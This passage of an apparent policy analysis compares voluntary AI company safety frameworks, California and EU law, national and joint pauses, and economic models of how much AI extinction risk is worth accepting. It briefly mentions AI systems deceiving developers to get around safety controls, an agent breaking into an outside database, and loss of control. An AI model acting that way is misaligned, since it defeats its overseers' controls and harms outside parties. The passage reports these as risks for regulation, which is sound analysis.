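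Operators accept this treatment from their peers because an accident at any plant threatens them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to that shared interest. Under US law, operators also share some of the cost of a major accident. The nuclear engineer Devanney points out that they in effect insure one another, and argues that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO.

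INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The NRC can license plants and fine companies for violations, and it did not routinely accept INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed an assessment to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

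| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI company frameworks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of poor performance | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, loss of managers, shutdown | Mainly bad publicity, and fines of up to $1 million in California |
| Who checks | The company itself | Staff from other plants | The company itself, with some invited reviewers |
| Shared fate | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Reputation and the threat of new rules |
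| Regulator behind the scheme | General pollution regulators | A licensing authority that can close plants | State and EU regulators, with no formal licensing |

Nobody can be sure how much INPO itself achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, the NRC was inspecting the same plants, and much of the praise comes from the industry. The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that a shared reputation is not enough, because chemical companies had one too. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that successful programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

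Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, so each would bear a large part of any damage to the industry's reputation. But AI companies compete more fiercely. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that companies share the consequences when their industry fails to regulate itself, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. An AI company may even gain from a rival's accident if customers switch to its models. AI companies also have more secrets to protect than nuclear plants do, since an engineer visiting from a rival could learn how to build a better model.

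### What others gain from published promises

Even an ineffective promise can help people outside the company that makes it. Frameworks give smaller developers, researchers and governments a free description of how to test for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum has also published technical reports on implementing frameworks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing more detail about how it identifies risks.

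Pressure can spread beyond the companies that make the promises. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole reduced emissions faster after Responsible Care began, and that the acceleration came from non-members. They suggest the programme may have drawn attention to companies that had not joined, but something else may have caused the change. An AI developer can also be hard to pressure if it operates in another country.

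The most lasting benefit of company frameworks may be that legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on their text. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The developer can change its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

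The law also requires information that companies had not consistently volunteered. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects staff from retaliation for disclosing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Incidents count as critical if, for example, a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, or a loss of control kills or injures someone. If an agent broke into an outside database without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

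In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must review their framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. But neither the EU nor California requires companies to list every changed commitment. In Zhu's sample, companies did not clearly identify 60 percent of changes in revisions made before California's law took effect and 67 percent in those made afterwards. The sample has only three revisions from before that date and five from after it, too few to show that disclosure got worse, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list each change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

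### False reassurance and delayed laws

Relying too much on a company's promise can also make outsiders less safe. Wang and colleagues warn that signing can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A customer who believes a model is well controlled may give it more access, and a legislator may move on to another problem.

The chemical industry offers some evidence of such an effect. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme, which suggests that outsiders had become more trusting. Their trust may have been partly justified, since members had fewer accidents, but members' pollution had not fallen any faster. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful. After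 an accident, a company can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent.

Delay in passing a law could matter more than misplaced trust in company frameworks. Suppose the chance of a severe AI accident is 2 percent a year, frameworks lower it to 1.8 percent, and a law would lower it to 1 percent. If the law arrives after one year, the yearly risks over five years add up to 6 percent without frameworks and 5.8 percent with them. If the frameworks reassure legislators and the law takes three years instead, the total is 7.4 percent. In this example, a three-month delay would cancel the benefit of the frameworks.

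It is unclear whether AI commitments have caused such a delay. In 2023, the companies told the White House that they intended to follow their commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect, and Congress has still not passed any for catastrophic risk. But Congress is slow on many subjects, and California's governor signed its law only two years after Anthropic published the first framework. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite earlier research that used once-confidential chemical industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Nobody has found comparable documents from AI companies. False reassurance is therefore a well-founded worry, but there is no good evidence yet that frameworks have delayed AI laws more than they have helped legislators write them.

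### Incumbents, antitrust and the companies' replies

When a law starts from company frameworks, the companies that wrote them influence what it requires. California's law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, then holds the developer to them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but the technology industry objected to the bill and it was vetoed. The law that later passed left the audits out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, thinks audit rules could return under the next governor.

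California's law gives large companies little opportunity to burden small rivals, because its framework requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The bigger danger for outsiders is that the rules require too little of the large companies. A federal law might set a higher national standard, but it might also replace state laws with something weaker.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it normally forbids rivals to agree to limit output or delay products, which would make customers pay more and wait longer. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be meant to improve safety, protect profits, or both, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The same rules often limit how far an industry can punish members that break a shared code, which is one reason Responsible Care had such weak sanctions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in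 2010, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies set up their own version of INPO. Oil & Gas Journal replied with two objections that also apply to AI companies. It said that collective action by oil executives raises more antitrust concerns than it does for regulated utilities, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information.

A law that requires every developer to wait or to accept inspection largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies can obey it without making agreements with each other. This is part of Amodei's case for legislation, and he accepts that voluntary measures are not enough without it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic also supported California's law. It would have preferred federal rules, but argued that AI development would not stop while Washington worked towards a consensus.

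OpenAI was among the companies that raised concerns about California's bill, but it now proposes capability thresholds for all frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute credits it with calling for global institutions that could slow development when necessary, but advises it to align its public-policy positions with its safety commitments.

Both companies have a commercial reason to want rules that also bind their rivals. Their argument may still be right, since the weak results of Responsible Care also suggest that promises need penalties. Support for rules that would hurt their own business, such as giving an outside body the power to stop a training run, would be a better test of their sincerity.

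## The three options side by side

The three options depend on different uncertain assumptions. The table gives a short judgment of each option and the assumption that matters most to it. The pause has two rows because a country that pauses alone faces a rival that keeps going.

| Option | Benefit | Externality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Zero by definition. Acceptable only if the existing risk is low. | Outsiders bear the whole risk but get new treatments and growth soonest. Depends on stronger models bringing large gains. | Easy to adopt, hard to keep up. Depends on governments staying out after a serious incident. |
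| Pause by one country | Anywhere from large to almost nothing. Depends on the first country to complete its takeoff being able to stop harm from the other's AI. | Delays AI's gains for people abroad as well as at home. Depends on how many deaths stronger AI would prevent. | One government can order it, but not for long. Depends on the length of its lead. |
| Verified joint pause | Probably the largest. Depends on safety research making progress during the pause. | The longest delay, with great power for the enforcers. Depends on the pause ending once developers meet its conditions. | The hardest to agree and check. Depends on inspectors finding a secret programme in time. |
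| Voluntary frameworks | Small to moderate. Depends on how much of the hazard comes from companies that follow one. | Little delay, and free safety methods for others. Depends on legislators not treating promises as a substitute for law. | Already in use, but easy to weaken. Depends on companies keeping costly promises when a rival is close. |

No option is best in every column, and which column matters most depends on the size of the existing risk. If doing nothing leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, even a perfect pause can remove only those 2 percentage points, and its drawbacks and difficulty may well outweigh that benefit. A measure with a poor chance of success can still be worth trying if the risk from doing nothing is 75 percent.

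### How outsiders limit voluntary frameworks

Some developers have no framework, and others may not follow the one they have. Let q be the share of the world's hazard that comes from developers who follow a framework, and let r be the fraction by which it cuts their hazard. The frameworks then remove qr of the total, so the cumulative hazard falls from H to

H(1 − qr).

Nobody has measured q or r. With illustrative values of q = 0.7 and r = 0.3, frameworks would remove 21 percent of the hazard. That would lower a starting risk of 75 percent to just under 67 percent, and one of 25 percent to about 20 percent.

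| Share of hazard covered (q) | Cut in that hazard (r) | 75% risk becomes | 25% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 67% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 62% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 34% | 8% |

In the more dangerous world, the chance of catastrophe would still be 34 percent even if the developers who follow frameworks became perfectly safe, because 30 percent of the hazard comes from elsewhere. Those developers would have to cut their own hazard by 90 percent to bring the chance down to 40 percent, the level in the AI Futures Project's example of a regulated takeoff.

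Frameworks can also change the outsiders' hazard. A company that delays a model may lose customers and researchers to a rival with no framework, which can then develop faster. With q = 0.7 and r = 0.3, a 70 percent rise in the outsiders' hazard would cancel the whole benefit. But a company that protects its model weights and methods is harder to copy, which lowers the outsiders' hazard.

The same arithmetic can compare frameworks with a pause. In Gan's two-country model, the risk is 80 percent at full speed and 7 percent with a joint pause of 24 months. Frameworks with the illustrative values would lower the risk only from 80 to 72 percent. Attempting a joint pause would therefore reduce expected risk more than frameworks would if the pause had more than an 11 percent chance of holding. If a failed attempt added 5 points of risk, perhaps because the safer country lost part of its lead, the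 required chance would be about 17 percent.

### What expert panels preferred

The 24 US experts in the RAND study by Romanosky and colleagues preferred voluntary safety standards to mandatory standards and audits. Over three rounds in early 2025, they judged how desirable and how feasible 11 kinds of measure were. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They considered government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising measures, and thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

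This gives some support to voluntary frameworks over stricter rules, but partly for a political reason, since a measure that would work well still gets a low feasibility rating if nobody expects Washington to adopt it. The panel would probably have been at least as doubtful about a compulsory pause. Members of both parties have since backed bills to make frameworks compulsory. The growing scepticism is also hard to interpret, because the experts may have heard good objections between rounds or may simply have drifted towards agreement.

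Another survey produced very different results on audits. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), specialists assessed 27 measures against four areas of risk. The top three were independent pre-release audits, pre-release risk assessments, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that each of these was effective in every area. They also considered a broad range of measures technically feasible. The two surveys are compatible if outside audits work but governments find it hard to require them.

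The Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025 compared doing nothing with "pragmatic mitigations". According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, these cover any pragmatic and cost-effective effort by organisations or governments, so the improvement the experts expected could come from company frameworks, laws or both.

### MIRI's case for a halt

Barnett and Scher considered two scenarios besides a Halt and Light-Touch. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI weak by threatening or attacking one another's projects.

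| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The Halt does at least as well as every other scenario on all four dangers, so it ranks first whether a reader worries more about war or about loss of control. Anyone who rejects the ranking would have to dispute the ratings or count something the ratings don't cover.

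The ratings for loss of control rest on Barnett and Scher's view that it is the default result of building superintelligence soon, because researchers have no robust way to steer such systems. A reader who puts that danger at 1 percent would not rate it high under Light-Touch. The misuse rating depends on their expectations that companies will openly release very capable models and that biological weapons will remain easier to make than to defend against. If a sceptic rated loss of control, misuse and war low under both Light-Touch and a Halt, the two would tie on those risks, and the Halt's slower benefits would count against it.

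The comparison also favours the Halt because the Halt's low ratings assume that countries have already agreed to stop and can check that everyone has. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of reaching that point separately, along with the admission that a halt is "not a complete strategy". A fairer comparison would rate an attempt at a halt, including the chance that it fails.

Suppose that low means a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, medium 20 percent and high 50 percent, and that the four dangers are independent. The total risk is then 31 percent under a Halt, 84 percent under Light-Touch and 88 percent under a US National Project. If a failed attempt at a halt led to a US National Project, the attempt would still be less risky than Light-Touch as long as it had more than about a 7 percent chance of success. On Barnett and Scher's ratings, the difficulty of achieving a halt is therefore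 a weak objection to attempting one, though the ratings themselves are much easier to challenge.

Lock-in is the only risk in their table that a Halt does not reduce. MIRI's 2026 summary argues, however, that countries could lower this risk by building the means to halt together. It also says that any safe route probably leaves fewer people in control of AI, and that this is more dangerous if one country already has a decisive advantage when the halt begins.

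Light-Touch covers both doing nothing and leaving safety to company promises, so the comparison offers no evidence on whether frameworks improve on doing nothing.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Economists have asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for everyone and can either build AI that takes over the economy or never build it. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by 30 percent a year in their main example, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at once. The planner is indifferent when

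(1 − p) × value of the future with AI = value of the future without it.

The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but if θ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent, so wellbeing counts for 3 percent less with each additional year into the future.

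| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | The same, if people now consume 100 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 realistic and conclude that the planner would rarely build such AI unless it was almost completely safe. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 changes the decision from clearly in favor of building it to clearly against.

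The very small figures in the middle column also depend on where the model sets zero wellbeing, which is at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, they already have 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that consumption could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. The last column uses the same equations but assumes that people consume 100 times the minimum. The acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 is then about 20 times as high, though still below 10 percent.

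The planner can only build AI immediately or never, but the same equations can also be used to evaluate a delay. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent today and that consumption starts at Growiec and Prettner's level. With θ at 1, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, and the planner would wait up to eight years to remove a 10 percent risk completely. With θ at 1.5 and a 20 percent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the risk, because people gain a safe year and lose very little by becoming rich later. The same reasoning applies the next year, so this planner would keep waiting until the risk was very low.

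A more patient planner may accept more or less extinction risk, depending on θ. At θ = 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45 to 88 percent, because the planner gives more weight to the endless gains from faster growth. At θ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Even slow growth brings people close to the ceiling over a long enough period, so the patient planner mainly wants them to survive.

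With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 5 percent, the planner would build AI that was certain to kill everyone after 118 years. With a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the planner would build it only if extinction were more than 3,500 years away.

When the population is growing, giving future people equal weight has the same effect in this model as lowering the discount rate. It makes the planner accept more risk to build AI immediately at θ = 1, and less at θ = 1.5. But if a pause is possible, caring more about future people favours waiting at both values of θ. The planner who would accept an 88 percent risk if the only alternative was never to build AI would also wait a year to reduce a 20 percent risk by 0.14 percentage points, because getting the benefits a year late is a small loss to a patient planner compared with extinction.

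These models leave out the lives that AI might save by curing diseases. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including them would make the gamble more attractive at any level of risk aversion.

### What a lower risk is worth in money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending is effective. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent.

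Jones's full model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios, and more than 20 percent in some, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1 percent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

The same value of life can be used to estimate how much a pause must reduce risk to justify the lost output. If a year's delay leaves US output 7 percent lower than it would have been in each of the next 20 years, the loss is about $126,000 a person, based on today's annual output of roughly $90,000 a person. To break even, the delay has to lower everyone's risk of death by about 1.3 percentage points, or about 0.4 points if output is only 2 percent lower. This estimate ignores discounting and future income growth, but it suggests that lost output could matter more than delayed cures, for which the break-even was about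 0.75 points. A government could also spend the money on safety research without a pause, which would avoid the lost output but give researchers less time.

### Slower adoption while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who can learn about the danger by waiting, unlike Growiec and Prettner's planner, who must choose without knowing whether AI is dangerous. Each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The planner is risk-neutral, so any caution comes from this irreversibility.

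In the paper's example, the planner initially believes there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that estimate, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points.

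If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

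The result depends on how harmful the technology is and how people learn about its harms. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that using the technology doesn't affect how fast people learn about its harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* changes that assumption. If people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when adoption can be reversed.

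Learning through use is a good reason to deploy AI whose failures people can survive and correct, but not AI that might cause extinction. A pause that stops only new capabilities partly avoids the conflict between learning from use and preventing catastrophe, because people can keep using existing models and learning from their failures. They would learn less about dangers that appear only in more capable models.

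### Commitments backed by law

Governments and companies can combine options. A law can make voluntary frameworks more effective by covering more developers and requiring more of each. In the coverage example, if a law raises q from 0.7 to 0.95 and r from 0.3 to 0.5, the risk in the more dangerous world falls from 67 to 52 percent. Raising q alone would lower it to 63 percent, and raising r alone would lower it to 59 percent. The combined reduction is larger than the sum of the separate reductions because the stricter rules also apply to the newly covered developers.

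A law that only holds companies to whatever commitments they have written, as California's mostly does, may raise r very little. Carlsmith would go much further within a country. A developer would have to show that its work was safe in at least as much detail as regulators now demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. It could not go ahead until a neutral third party certified that it had met clear standards. Any company that failed would in effect have to pause, while others could continue.

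Some additions need no new federal law. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for risks and well-designed programmes for disclosing them. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* argues that businesses and civil society can partly make up for gaps in government action, for example by using market pressure to reward safety. These measures could make promises easier to check, but they would not stop a developer determined to race.

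Acemoglu and Lensman also find that combining a tax on using the new technology with a "regulatory sandbox" can work better than either policy alone. A single tax rate delays adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. The sandbox can change that order by letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely while high-risk sectors wait. For AI, a government might leave most uses of existing models alone and restrict only those where failure would be hardest to reverse.

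### A pause prepared but not yet used

The MIRI summary proposes an "off switch" for times when a halt is not politically possible. Governments would build the inspections, laws and institutions a halt would need, without yet deciding to stop. People who doubt that AI will escape control might still want an off switch, because the same monitoring could help against terrorism and other misuse. Carlsmith calls a similar idea "building the brakes".

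Preparation is valuable because it raises the chance that a pause would hold. Suppose it raises that chance from 5 to 25 percent for a joint pause, and governments have a 50 percent chance of ever calling for one. If a successful pause lowers the risk by 73 percentage points, as in Gan's 24-month example, preparation lowers the expected risk by 0.5 × 0.2 × 73, or about 7 points. That is almost as much as voluntary frameworks achieve with the illustrative values, and a government could prepare for a pause while also relying on those frameworks.

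A joint pause may depend less on deterrence than Gan's example suggests. In Carlsmith's example, a country does not always gain by advancing. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush as well, but if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

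Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at v, and a shared future at (1 + v)/2. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so a country would have to dislike its rival's leadership intensely to rush. Inspectors would then mainly need to reassure each side that the other was waiting, which is easier than making cheating unprofitable. This works only if both governments believe in the danger, because a leader who thinks superintelligence is safe would not expect rushing to add 40 points of risk.

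A prepared pause also needs a trigger. MIRI thinks an AI disaster might persuade governments to act, but warns that a catastrophe could come without any smaller disaster first. Governments could instead agree in advance on which capabilities would start a pause, adapting the thresholds already in company frameworks. Outside evaluators would have to do the testing, because a company whose own results could start a pause would have a strong reason to find that its model fell just short of the threshold.
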